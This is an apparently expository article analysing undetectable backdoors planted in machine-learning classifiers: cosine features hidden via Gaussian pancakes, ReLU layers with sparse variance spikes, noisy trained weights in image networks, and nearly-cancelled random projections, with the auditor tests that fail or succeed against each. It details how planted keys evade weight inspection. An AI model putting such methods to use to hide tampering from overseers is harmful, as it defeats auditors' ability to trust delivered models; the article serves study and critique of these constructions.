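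Snoogle chooses r, and m is at most some power of d, so a large enough r satisfies the condition. The published proof uses the rule r > a + 10, which doesn't always make r large enough. If m is about d³, for instance, the condition requires r > 3a + 1.5. With a = 10, r = 21 satisfies the rule but not the condition, so the proof fails. Taking a larger r fixes this. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) also found the rule poorly justified in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. If only some inputs have the margin, the key is guaranteed to work only on those. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that inputs without the margin are close to the decision boundary, where ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples should succeed.

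### Gaussian pancakes

Snoogle needs vectors g that have this property and still look Gaussian. Write the key as s = γu, where γ is the key's length and u is a vector of length 1. For an honest g, ⟨g,u⟩ follows the ordinary bell curve. For a planted g, only thin slices of that curve remain, around ±0.5/γ, ±1.5/γ, ±2.5/γ and so on. In all directions perpendicular to u, the planted vectors are ordinary Gaussians.

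A cloud of such vectors forms a stack of thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. With γ = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart. If ⟨g,s⟩ typically misses its half-integer by 0.001, each layer is about 0.00005 thick. Someone who knew the direction u could project the vectors onto it and see the gaps between layers. In a projection onto almost any other direction, the layers overlap and the cloud looks like an ordinary Gaussian one.

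The obvious test is to look for a direction in which the weights vary too much or too little. A short calculation shows why it fails. For averages like the variance, only the slowest ripple in the pattern of slices matters much, and this ripple multiplies the bell curve by 1 − 2cos(2πγt). The average of t²cos(2πγt) over the bell curve is (1 − 4π²γ²)exp(−2π²γ²). The variance along u is therefore about

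1 + 8π²γ² exp(−2π²γ²),

instead of the 1 that an honest layer would have. For γ = 20 the excess is below 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰, and no layer of any feasible size could reveal it. For γ = 1 it is about 0.0000002. But for γ = 0.5 it is 0.14, and an ordinary calculation of variances would find it in a layer with many more features than inputs. So a key can't be very short and stay hidden.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced the problem behind this construction, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector y and a number

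z = γ⟨y,u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a fixed secret direction, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. The task is to tell such samples from ones in which z is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y. Keeping only the samples whose z is close to one chosen value gives pancakes. Bruna and colleagues chose 0, while Goldwasser and colleagues use ½ because half a cycle is what reverses a cosine.

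The secrecy depends on the error e. Bruna and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that finds the secret direction when there is no error. Snoogle therefore can't place ⟨g,s⟩ exactly on the half-integers, and the proof needs a margin to absorb the resulting error.

### Why the pancakes should be hard to find

Nobody has proved outright that CLWE is hard. Bruna and colleagues proved instead that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximately solving lattice problems. The result applies when γ is at least 2√n in n dimensions and the error isn't too small. (They use a narrower Gaussian, so with the standard Gaussians used here the threshold is about 0.8√n.)

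Their argument turns a lattice problem into CLWE samples. The dual of a lattice L consists of the vectors whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. The problem is to find a dual lattice vector v given a target t = v + w, where w is a short unknown offset. For each random point y drawn from L, ⟨y,t⟩ = ⟨y,v⟩ + ⟨y,w⟩. The first term is a whole number, so the fractional part of ⟨y,t⟩ depends on w but not on v.

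A one-dimensional example shows this. Let L be the multiples of 4, so the dual lattice consists of the multiples of 0.25. Take v = 0.75, w = 0.02 and t = 0.77. For the lattice point y = 12, the product with t is 12 × 0.77 = 9.24. Its fractional part, 0.24, equals 12 × 0.02.

In many dimensions, adding Gaussian noise to the points y makes them stop looking like lattice points. Together with the fractional parts, the noisy points form CLWE samples whose secret direction is that of w. Anyone who can solve CLWE can therefore find w, and with it the dual lattice vector v. A quantum procedure from earlier work by Oded Regev uses this ability to produce shorter random points of L. Repeating the two steps shortens the points further until they solve the original problem.

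The argument works for every lattice, including the hardest ones, so a fast method for random CLWE instances would solve approximate lattice problems for all of them. This matters because Snoogle draws its key at random, and some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy for typical random instances.

Goldwasser and colleagues base their backdoor on the assumption that at least one of two such problems is too hard for efficient quantum algorithms. One is estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a factor polynomial in n, and the other is finding n short, linearly independent vectors. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, later gave a more direct argument, starting from Learning With Errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations in whole numbers modulo q. Much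 of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that problem. Their argument also needs no quantum step, so a fast CLWE algorithm would break lattice problems on an ordinary computer. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), cryptographers have since built public-key encryption schemes directly on Gaussian pancakes, which gives people other reasons to try to break them.

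Other evidence doesn't depend on lattices. Bruna and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find the pancakes using only estimates of averages over the samples, even very accurate ones. This rules out many standard statistical methods, but an efficient algorithm that makes cleverer use of individual samples could still exist.

### From the random layer to the whole model

The argument so far covers only the vectors g. The bank receives a complete model, including a readout trained on those vectors, and training might conceivably reveal a difference that can't be detected in the vectors alone.

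If CLWE is hard, no efficient test can tell backdoored models from honest ones. Suppose an auditor had such a test. Someone who received m vectors of unknown origin could draw the shifts b, train a readout on top, and give the finished model to the auditor. This procedure gives exactly an honest model if the vectors were honest and exactly a backdoored one if they were pancakes. The test would then reveal where the vectors came from, which the hardness of CLWE rules out. The argument still works if the auditor has the training data.

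The last ingredient makes the key sparse, so that it changes only a few entries of the input. Snoogle picks k of the d input entries at random, uses pancakes for the weights on those entries, and draws ordinary Gaussian weights for the rest. Anyone could add Gaussian columns to a set of pancakes, so a test that detected the sparse version would also detect the original one.

By the main theorem, for any constant c, Snoogle can plant a key with at most k = d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length of 2√k. Adding the key to any valid input reverses the model's answer under the margin assumption, and the backdoor is white-box undetectable under the lattice hypothesis. With d = 10,000 input entries, the key changes at most 100 entries and has length 20 when c = 2, and changes at most 10 entries and has length about 6.3 when c = 4.

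The theorem is also weak at realistic sizes such as these. The lattice problems behind a key with k entries have only k dimensions. With k = 10 they are easy, so the theorem offers no real protection, although an auditor would still have to guess which 10 of the 10,000 entries to examine, out of about 3 × 10³³ possibilities. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and doesn't give the layer size at which detection becomes impractical.

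The protection also holds only against auditors with limited computing power. In an honest layer with 10,000 features, the probability that a candidate key s with 100 non-zero entries gives a ⟨g,s⟩ within 0.01 of a half-integer is about 0.02 for one feature and about 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ for all of them. By a rough count, there are fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates that differ enough to matter, so an honest layer has practically no chance of containing a working key. An auditor with unlimited time could try every candidate, and a working one would prove tampering.

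### One observed use gives the key away

An attacker uses the backdoor by adding a key to the input, and the key is the same for every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can therefore recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and call the backdoor highly replicable.

The bank could easily get the key from a single customer. Suppose it turns down an application, and the customer buys Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" service and applies again. If nothing else has changed, the difference between the two applications is the key. The bank can then take the dot product of this difference with each vector g. In a layer with no backdoor, each result has about a 0.04 chance of lying within 0.02 of a half-integer, so the chance that all the results do is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for 100 features. Finding this pattern in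 Snoogle's layer would therefore be very strong evidence against Snoogle.

Collins and colleagues note that even without a matching pair, repeated use of the key could leave a pattern in the logs. The definition of undetectability covers only the model as delivered, so the theorem does not guarantee that Snoogle will stay undetected once customers start using the key.

Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this problem. It adds a routine to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the model returns whatever answer the input specifies. Each use needs a new signature, and seeing old ones doesn't help anyone forge another. This backdoor is black-box undetectable, but it isn't guaranteed to be white-box undetectable, because the construction doesn't hide the signature check within the network. Goldwasser and colleagues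 leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and safe against this kind of copying.

### Is the key worth having?

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what the best efficient attacker can do without the key, and they consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength is above one. They state that the cosine backdoor's strength is less than one, which means an attacker without the key can do better than the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

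They don't derive this. The explanation below is a reconstruction from the kernel formula and doesn't come from either paper.

A backdoor that reverses answers can be judged by comparing how far someone with the key and someone without it must move the input. Adding any vector v chosen without knowledge of the key shifts each feature's phase by ⟨g,v⟩ cycles, which has a standard deviation of ‖v‖ across features. The kernel exp(−2π²‖v‖²) measures how much the new features still resemble the old ones. It is 0.007 when ‖v‖ = 0.5 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹ when ‖v‖ = 1. By then the phases are spread almost evenly over the cycle, wherever they started.

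The readout now adds up features that have almost nothing to do with those it would have received for x. Take a layer of 10,000 features and readout weights of length 1, for which the total can reach about 70. If the attacker moves the input by 0.5 in a random direction, at most about 0.5 of the original total survives. The scrambled features contribute a random amount with a typical size of 0.7. After a move of length 1, practically nothing of the original is left, and the new answer is close to a coin toss. (This assumes that the readout has no constant term and that no training examples happen to lie near the new point.)

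An attacker who can check the result will therefore need about two tries on average, and the chance that ten tries all fail is about one in a thousand. Snoogle's key has length 2√k, which is at least 2 and is 20 in the example with 100 changed entries. The attacker's moves are a twentieth of that length. They can also be sparser, because adding 1 to a single entry of the input is a move of length 1.

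The only experiment on this backdoor fits the explanation. Collins and colleagues built small versions of it. A random fake key flipped about 49% of answers, while the real key flipped between 74% and nearly all of them, depending on the settings.

An attacker who has the weights can probably do much better than random moves. If the trained readout weights behave roughly like random ones, the gradient of the total has a length of about 2π√(d/2), or 440 for 10,000 input entries. Moving against the gradient should reduce a total of 10 to zero within a distance of about 0.02, a thousandth of the key's length.

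This also bears on the claim by Goldwasser and colleagues that planted changes are far smaller than natural adversarial ones. For general classifiers, the comparison depends on how one scales the inputs, but cosine features have a built-in scale. The kernel is almost zero beyond a distance of roughly half a unit, so the model can learn about an input only from examples within that distance. The key moves the input by at least two units, so the kernel similarity between the altered input and the original is almost zero.

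A shorter key would help Snoogle, and Gupte and colleagues show that keys can be shorter and sparser than in the original theorem, but they can't be short enough. Bruna and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the pancakes from the variances in about exp(γ²) time. The key therefore stays hidden from efficient auditors only if its length keeps growing with d, even if very slowly, whereas a move of length 1 scrambles the features at any d. Both effects depend on the factor exp(−2π²‖s‖²). If it is large, an auditor can find the key from the variance, but making it tiny by lengthening the key means that any other vector of the same length scrambles the features.

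The key has one advantage over a random move. It always reverses the model's answer on inputs with enough margin, and its holder doesn't need access to the model. A random move gives a random answer, so the attacker has to query the model to find out what it is. The key is therefore useful to a loan applicant who gets only one attempt.

An outsider also cannot work out such a universal vector from the weights. Anyone can check a candidate by calculating ⟨g,v⟩ for each feature, and no vector of moderate length passes in large honest layers. An efficient method for finding one in planted layers would therefore distinguish them from honest layers and contradict the lattice hypothesis. The cosine backdoor thus gives whoever planted it little advantage in finding the smallest alteration that changes a decision, but a large advantage in changing decisions blindly with a single vector.

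### What an inspection of the weights can't certify

The objection about strength does not affect the proof of undetectability. Suppose a regulator has an efficient procedure that reads all the weights of a cosine-feature model and certifies that no single moderately long vector reverses all its decisions. This is true of large, honestly trained models. If the procedure certifies 99% of them, it must also certify almost exactly 99% of the backdoored models, and the certificate is false for every backdoored model with the required margin. An efficient procedure that could distinguish the two kinds of model would also solve the lattice problems.

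Goldwasser and colleagues also argue that undetectable backdoors can make it impossible for any efficient test to certify that a model is robust to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced models without adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor for that method would produce models that no efficient test could distinguish from the robust ones, but that have an adversarial example near every input. The reasoning is sound, but cosine features illustrate it poorly, because honestly trained models of this kind seem to have adversarial examples much closer to their inputs than the key's length. For these models, the proof shows only that no efficient test can certify the absence of a single key that works on every input.

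The result also covers only models with a single hidden layer of cosines, whose Gaussian weights the trainer supplies and nobody changes afterwards. For these models, reading the weights isn't enough to rule out a backdoor without knowing where they came from. The proof no longer applies if the bank draws the vectors g itself or can verify how Snoogle drew them.

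## Can a random ReLU layer conceal one, and does the argument extend to trained weights?

Modern networks rarely use cosines, but many use ReLUs. To show that their approach doesn't depend on cosines, Goldwasser and colleagues also plant a backdoor in a frozen random layer of ReLU features. They give only a proof sketch and say they did not try to optimise the construction. Two groups have since tried to extend the idea to trained image classifiers: Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They disagree about what a backdoored model should be compared with, a question that hardly arises for random layers.

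### A little extra variance in a secret direction

The honest model has m features of the form ReLU(⟨g,x⟩), where each g is a row of d standard Gaussian weights. It averages the features and outputs "yes" if the average is above a threshold τ. Only τ is learned in training. All valid inputs have Euclidean norm 1.

To plant the backdoor, Snoogle picks a secret direction u, a vector of length 1 with only k non-zero entries. It then draws each row g from a Gaussian whose variance is 1 + θ along u and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Statisticians call this extra variance a spike of size θ. To use the backdoor, the key holder adds λu to an input, where λ is the length of the change.

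The ReLU of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An ordinary input has σ = 1, so the model's average is about 0.40. If the input is roughly perpendicular to u, adding λu raises σ to √(1 + λ²(1+θ)). With θ = 0.4 and λ = 2.5, σ is about 3.1 and the average rises to 1.25, well above any sensible threshold. The key therefore turns "no" into "yes" but doesn't turn "yes" into "no", whereas the cosine key reverses either answer.

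This model can compute very little. By the same formula, an honest layer's average is about 0.40 times the length of the input, regardless of its contents. With 4,000 features and inputs of length 1, the average typically differs from 0.40 by only 0.009. These small differences depend on the random draw, and adjusting τ can't make them predict who will repay a loan. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the training procedure as a reasonable heuristic or a starting point for further optimisation, but their proof doesn't cover that optimisation.

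The key also gives its holder little advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues don't compare it with other changes to the input, but their formula allows the comparison. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every ReLU feature by the same number, so anyone can make the average 3.5 times as large by adding 2.5x to x. The key in the example has the same length as 2.5x but makes the average only 3.1 times as large. An attacker who wants to change just one entry can add 2.5 to it, which typically makes the average 2.7 times as large. The formal claim also assumes that θ is at most 1 and λ is greater than 1/θ, so the key is always longer than the input, and the bank could catch its use by checking the length of each input.

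### How large can the spike be before it shows?

An auditor who sees the rows must decide whether they have extra variance along some unknown sparse direction, which is the detection version of sparse PCA. An example is a layer with d = 1,000 inputs, m = 4,000 rows, a key with k = 40 non-zero entries, and a spike of θ = 0.4.

An auditor who knew u could easily detect the spike. The rows' variance along u is 1.4 instead of 1, and with 4,000 rows the sampling error is about 0.022, so the excess is 18 standard deviations. Without u, the obvious check is the variance of the weights on each input entry, but the spike is spread over 40 entries and raises each of their variances by only 0.01, less than half the sampling error.

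The auditor can also check all directions at once by computing the largest eigenvalue of the rows' covariance matrix, which is their largest variance in any direction. Even an honest layer has high variance in some directions, because there are so many. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the eigenvalues of a large honest layer lie between (1 − √(d/m))² and (1 + √(d/m))², here 0.25 and 2.25. By another standard result, the BBP transition, a spike pushes the largest eigenvalue above this range only if θ exceeds √(d/m), which is 0.5 here. A spike of 1 would move it to about 2.5, but a spike of 0.4 leaves it near 2.25.

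A more powerful test uses the fact that u is sparse. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) describes an exhaustive search that computes the largest eigenvalue for every possible set of k entries. Restricting the test to k entries leaves fewer directions in which noise can produce a large eigenvalue, so the search detects spikes with strength above about √(k log d/m), or 0.26. But it has to check more than 10⁷¹ sets of 40 entries.

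The best efficient methods that exploit sparsity need a spike of about k/√m, or 0.63 in the example. The ordinary eigenvalue test can detect smaller spikes here because k is larger than √d, which is about 32. Spikes between roughly 0.26 and 0.5 are therefore detectable in principle, but not by these efficient tests. The table shows how this range depends on the size of the layer and the key.

| Inputs d | Rows m | Key entries k | Exhaustive search | Efficient sparse methods | Largest eigenvalue |
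|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 400 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

These formulas leave out constant factors, which could change the range considerably at realistic sizes. With k = 10, there may be no gap.

Goldwasser and colleagues state their result too broadly. Their lemma allows the spike to be any constant size when k is at most about √d and m is proportional to d. But the theorem by Brennan and Bresler that they rely on holds only for spikes below about k/√m, so the spike can stay near a constant size only if k is close to √d. Suppose d and m are both a million and k is 32. A spike of 0.5 would raise the variance on each affected entry by 0.016, which is 11 times the sampling error, so an auditor could find those entries by checking them one by one. To stay hidden, the spike must be below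 about 0.03, and the key then raises the output at most 1.6% more than an ordinary vector of the same length would.

### Why finding the spike should be hard

The evidence that no efficient test can close the gap comes from the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph of N points, in which each pair is joined with probability ½. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to each other, and when N is very large, the largest clique in such a graph usually has roughly 2 log₂ N points. A clique is planted by choosing K points at random and joining all of them to each other. The problem is to tell graphs with a planted clique from graphs without one.

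With N = 10,000, where that formula still overestimates, the largest clique that occurs by chance usually has about 21 points. A much larger planted clique is therefore detectable in principle by searching through groups of points, but the known efficient algorithms need K to be around √N, or 100. Under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient algorithm can detect cliques whose size grows more slowly than √N. Brennan and Bresler report that several broad families of algorithms provably fail in this range, though this doesn't rule out every algorithm.

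Brennan and Bresler show how to convert a graph into rows of numbers without knowing whether it contains a planted clique, or where. Up to a small error, an ordinary graph becomes ordinary Gaussian rows, and a graph with a clique becomes rows with a spike. Anyone with an efficient test for spikes could therefore use it to detect cliques.

Earlier conversions turned each row of the graph's table of connections directly into a row of numbers. This wastes information, because a clique appears in both the rows and the columns of the table, while a spike affects only certain columns of the weights. Brennan and Bresler instead turn the table into a covariance matrix, where a spike also appears in both rows and columns, and then generate rows with this covariance.

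This makes the argument robust for very sparse keys. If someone found an efficient way to detect much smaller cliques, but cliques below size N^α remained hard to detect for some smaller α, spikes with k below about m^(α/3) would still be as hard to detect as before. For less sparse keys, Brennan and Bresler need the full conjecture, and they prove the result for a version of the problem in which the spike's size and number of entries can vary slightly.

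Still, this is a weaker foundation than the lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor. The assumed hardness of those problems rests on the hardest lattices, while planted clique is a conjecture about random graphs. An exhaustive search for cliques also takes only about N^(log N) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. Choudhary and colleagues note that sparse PCA also has algorithms that run faster than exponential time.

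### A small advantage that adds up

Both 2026 papers note that the remaining advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The conjecture is only that an efficient test's advantage shrinks to zero as the problem grows, while the cryptographic standard also sets how fast it must shrink.

The planted clique problem can't meet that standard, because an auditor can do slightly better than chance by counting connections. With N = 10,000 and K = 40, a planted clique adds about 390 connections to about 25 million. The total varies by about 3,500 from graph to graph, so someone who guesses from the count is right about 52% of the time. The advantage over chance is proportional to K²/N, so it shrinks only as a power of N when K is a power of N.

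The ReLU layer has the same weakness. In the example with 4,000 rows and 1,000 inputs, the squares of all the weights should add up to 4 million, with a standard deviation of about 2,800. A spike of 0.4 adds 1,600 on average. The sum from one layer is weak evidence, but an auditor who uses it to guess whether the layer has a spike is still right about 61% of the time, even though the largest eigenvalue looks normal.

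Suppose Snoogle delivers 100 such layers to different banks, each with its own key, and the banks pool their results. The expected excess grows 100-fold but the random variation only tenfold, so the combined excess is almost six standard deviations. If the advantage were negligible, no realistic number of layers would be enough for detection.

### Trained weights plus noise

None of this applies directly to a trained classifier, because nobody knows the probability distribution of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues get around this by adding Gaussian noise to some of the weights in the final, fully connected layers of a trained image classifier, which gives those weights a known distribution. This noisy classifier is their clean reference. The backdoored classifier has the same kind of noise plus a spike in a secret direction, and the spike responds to a faint pattern added to an image.

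The proof shows that if sparse PCA is hard and the spike is small enough, no efficient test has a constant advantage in telling weights with pure Gaussian noise added from weights with spiked Gaussian noise added. When one layer is altered, an auditor who knows the original weights can subtract them, which leaves either pure Gaussian noise or Gaussian noise with a spike. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, so knowing the original weights doesn't help the auditor.

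The argument for several layers is weaker. The secret direction in one layer depends on random choices in the previous layer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an auditor can't exploit this link, because recovering the directions would require solving sparse PCA. But a test might detect the link without recovering the directions. This problem doesn't affect their ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models, because they alter only one layer in each.

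The argument also requires the noisy reference to be harmless. If the original classifier's margin on an input is large enough and the noise is small enough, the noise can't change the answer, so it can't create a backdoor on that input. In tests with three types of network on three image datasets, the original and noisy classifiers gave the same answer for between 97.2% and nearly 100% of test images.

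The experiments with the backdoor itself are much less convincing as evidence of undetectability, because the spikes were far larger than the theorem allows. For ResNet-18 on a ten-class dataset, the altered layer has ten rows of 512 weights, and the secret direction has 22 non-zero entries in a suitable coordinate system. The theorem then needs the spike size θ to be well below about 17. Multiplying out the ratios that Choudhary and colleagues report gives values of θ between about 9,200 and 25,600.

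An auditor with the original weights could easily detect such a spike. Noise alone changes each row by a squared length of about 512 times the noise variance, and the spike adds thousands of times the variance on average. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because θ/k doesn't grow systematically with the width of the layer. But a constant ratio does not satisfy the theorem, which requires θ to become small compared with its bound.

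The backdoor also lowers accuracy, which can reveal it. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the noisy ResNet-18 reference averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. The backdoored version averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. A cut-off at 85% would separate most backdoored runs from most reference runs. The Vision Transformer lost much less accuracy, with an average drop of at most 1.4 points on each of the three datasets.

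The pattern produced the attacker's chosen answer for 93.5% to 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. On traffic signs, the average success rate was between 61% and 75%, with large differences between runs. Three published backdoor detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12. One classified nearly every model of a given type the same way, whether or not it had a backdoor. None of the three compares the weights with the original, so their failure is weak evidence of what the auditor in the theorem could do.

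### A direction the network already uses

Eggen and colleagues observe that any network that separates two classes must have internal directions along which the classes differ. They strengthen one of these directions instead of a random one. A faint pattern added to images of one class then moves them along that direction, towards another class.

The paper does not prove that the argument extends to trained weights. It describes detection as a test between two unknown distributions, one for clean trained weights and one for backdoored weights. It conjectures that, for some settings, no practical test has a useful probability of correctly rejecting the hypothesis that the weights are clean. The formal guarantee mentioned in its conclusion applies to the idealised random layer, and the paper acknowledges among its limitations that undetectability remains a conjecture. It also gives no range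 of spike sizes or layer dimensions in which the conjecture should hold.

The conjecture depends on a different kind of difficulty from the one in sparse PCA. Eggen and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the size of the spike and can estimate its direction from how the network separates the two classes. That would be enough to detect the spike in a random layer, as the calculation with 18 standard deviations showed. In a trained layer, the auditor can measure the variance along that direction but doesn't know what it would have been without tampering.

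For the same reason, an unusually large eigenvalue doesn't prove that a direction was planted. Training also creates strong directions, and Eggen and colleagues argue that there's no general way to tell a learned direction from a planted one. They assume that the auditor lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train clean networks for comparison. An auditor who could train them would have a sample from the missing distribution of clean networks.

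In their experiments, the backdoor succeeded on 85% to 100% of the targeted images across 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes. But the patterns also fooled clean networks, sometimes nearly as often, so tampering with the weights accounts for most of the effect in some cases and hardly any in others. For one pair of tissue types, the success rate was 96% without the backdoor and 100% with it. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised it from almost nothing to 89%.

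Accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as nine points for ResNet-18 and three for the Vision Transformer. A client who doesn't know how accurate an honest network would have been might not notice.

### Which models count as clean?

Eggen and colleagues object that the clean reference used by Choudhary and colleagues is not the original model, and that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. Ordinary training doesn't end by adding Gaussian noise to selected weights. An auditor might easily notice the added noise, even without being able to tell whether it contains a spike.

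Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that a model is clean or backdoored according to what it does, so the reference need not resemble a normally trained model. The noisy model behaves almost exactly like the original, so a sound detector must accept it. If the detector can't distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one, it must usually accept the backdoored one too.

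This is a good argument against a detector meant to judge any set of weights by behaviour alone. It is less persuasive for the bank, which must decide whether to accept a delivery. The bank could reject every model with unexplained noise in its final layers. It would wrongly reject the harmless noisy models, but that would do little harm if honest suppliers never send them. If the original weights are public, the bank can also compare the two files and ask why they differ. The theorem would matter more in practice if honest suppliers routinely added the same kind of noise, for example to protect the privacy of training data.

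Eggen and colleagues also make a less important objection, that the proof relies on ReLUs while many modern networks use smoother functions. But the proof of undetectability concerns only the weights, so it would be the same with any activation function. ReLUs matter for the separate arguments that the backdoor works and that the noise is harmless.

Eggen and colleagues compare against the weights that training would actually have produced. An auditor would want this comparison, but nobody can write down the distribution of those weights. Their claim is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which they call an open problem. Choudhary and colleagues have a theorem, but it uses a comparison that an auditor may have good reason to reject.

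The design of an untrained layer specifies the reference distribution. If a Gaussian layer with 4,000 rows and 1,000 inputs is sampled honestly, its largest eigenvalue is about 2.25 and varies by about 0.01 between draws. A value of 2.5 would be overwhelming evidence that somebody had not followed the design. In a trained layer, the same value could result from something the network learned, and the auditor would have no way to calculate how often that happens.

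## Can a random projection be planted so that no test can tell?

An auditor with unlimited time could expose both the cosine key and a large enough ReLU spike, because honest layers almost never contain anything like them. Bogdanov and colleagues presented a construction at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 that would defeat even this auditor. Their key is a vector that a random projection maps close to zero. Almost every honest projection of the right shape has many such vectors, so the planter's only advantage is knowing one.

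### A vector that the layer nearly cancels

The frozen layer is a matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. It turns an input x, a list of n whole numbers, into the m numbers Ax. Snoogle picks a secret vector z whose entries are each randomly +1 or −1, and arranges for Az to be almost zero. Then A(x+z) = Ax + Az is almost the same as Ax, so the later layers give nearly the same output for x and x+z.

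In an honest matrix, the product of a row with z is a sum of n Gaussian numbers and is typically about √n in size. Snoogle first draws this product from the same bell curve, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is very small. It then draws a random Gaussian row that has exactly this product with z.

This hardly changes the individual weights. With n = 10,000, the product for an honest row is typically about 100. Spreading a correction of 100 over 10,000 entries shifts each weight by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of the corresponding entry in z, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

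### Counting the vectors that would work

The planted matrix is still not exactly Gaussian. Suppose each row has only two entries, so that the vector z is (1,1), (1,−1), or the negative of either. A row near (1,1) has a tiny dot product with two of these four vectors, a row near (0,0) with all four, and a row near (1,0) with none. So, compared with honest sampling, the planting procedure favours rows near (0,0) twice as much as rows near (1,1), and never produces rows near (1,0).

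For a whole matrix, let N(A) be the number of vectors z with entries ±1 for which every entry of Az lies between −κ√n and κ√n. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the planted density of A is the honest density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where E[N] is the average over honest matrices. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore

½ E|N(A)/E[N] − 1|.

If every honestly sampled matrix had the same number of solutions, the distance would be zero. An auditor's ability to detect planting depends entirely on how much this number varies among them.

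Suppose a matrix has m = 100 rows and n = 10,000 columns, and κ = 2.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A standard Gaussian number falls between −κ and κ with probability about 0.8κ, or 2⁻⁹⁹, so a given vector z meets the condition on all 100 rows with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors, so an unplanted matrix has 2¹⁰⁰ solutions on average, or about 10³⁰. If κ were half as large, the average would be about one. If κ were smaller still, most unplanted matrices would have no solution. So if κ is much below 2^(−n/m), an auditor with unlimited time can detect the planting by checking whether a solution exists.

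The variation in N depends on pairs of solutions. If any two vectors were solutions independently of each other, E[N²] would equal E[N]² and N would not vary at all. But two random ±1 vectors are not exactly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them, ρ, is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01 here. A row that nearly cancels one vector is then slightly more likely to cancel the other, by a factor of at most 1/√(1−ρ²), or 1.00005. Over 100 rows this becomes 1.005, and averaging over all pairs gives approximately

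E[N²]/E[N]² ≈ 1/√(1 − m/n) ≈ 1 + m/(2n).

Nearly all the variation comes from pairs of vectors that are almost at right angles, which Bogdanov and colleagues find somewhat surprising. These pairs have tiny links, but they dominate because there are so many of them. Pairs of very similar vectors are much more strongly linked, but there are too few of them to matter if κ is a little above its limit.

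In the example, N therefore varies by about 7% between honest matrices. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total variation distance by half of this, 3.5%. An auditor who receives one layer, equally likely to be honest or planted, can guess which it is correctly at most about 52% of the time, however much computing power they have. This calculation leaves out some error terms. The published theorem bounds the distance by a constant times √((m/n) log(n/m)), plus a term that vanishes quickly as m grows.

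The same bound holds for the finished network, by the argument used for the cosine layer. Snoogle can train the later layers on any data by any method, as long as it would train them the same way with an honest matrix.

### The trace that remains

A planted row has almost no component along z, so it varies freely in only n − 1 of the n directions. On average, this lowers the sum of the squares of all the weights from mn to about mn − m. In the example, the average falls by 100 from a million, while the sum's standard deviation is about 1,400. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a test based on this sum has an advantage of order √(m/n), so their bound on the distance can't be improved by more than the logarithmic factor.

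An advantage of this size is not negligible by the cryptographic standard, and it adds up, as with the ReLU spike. If Snoogle delivered 3,000 layers of this shape, each with its own key, the combined shortfall would be almost four standard deviations. The guarantee that no test can detect the planting covers only one layer or a few, and it gets stronger only as the layer compresses its input more.

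### Why nobody else can find a collision

An honest matrix in the example has about 10³⁰ vectors that would work as keys, so the backdoor is useful only if people without the key can't find a vector that works.

The case of a single row is number partitioning, which asks how to split a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. A method by Karmarkar and Karp repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. On 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 it ends with a difference of 2, although an even split exists (8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4). For n random Gaussian numbers, the best split has a difference of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, while this method reaches only about 2^(−c log² n) for some constant c. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove that no efficient method can do much better if the best known lattice algorithms are close to optimal. Under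 that assumption, no efficient method can reach a difference of 2^(−log^(3+ε) n) for any constant ε > 0.

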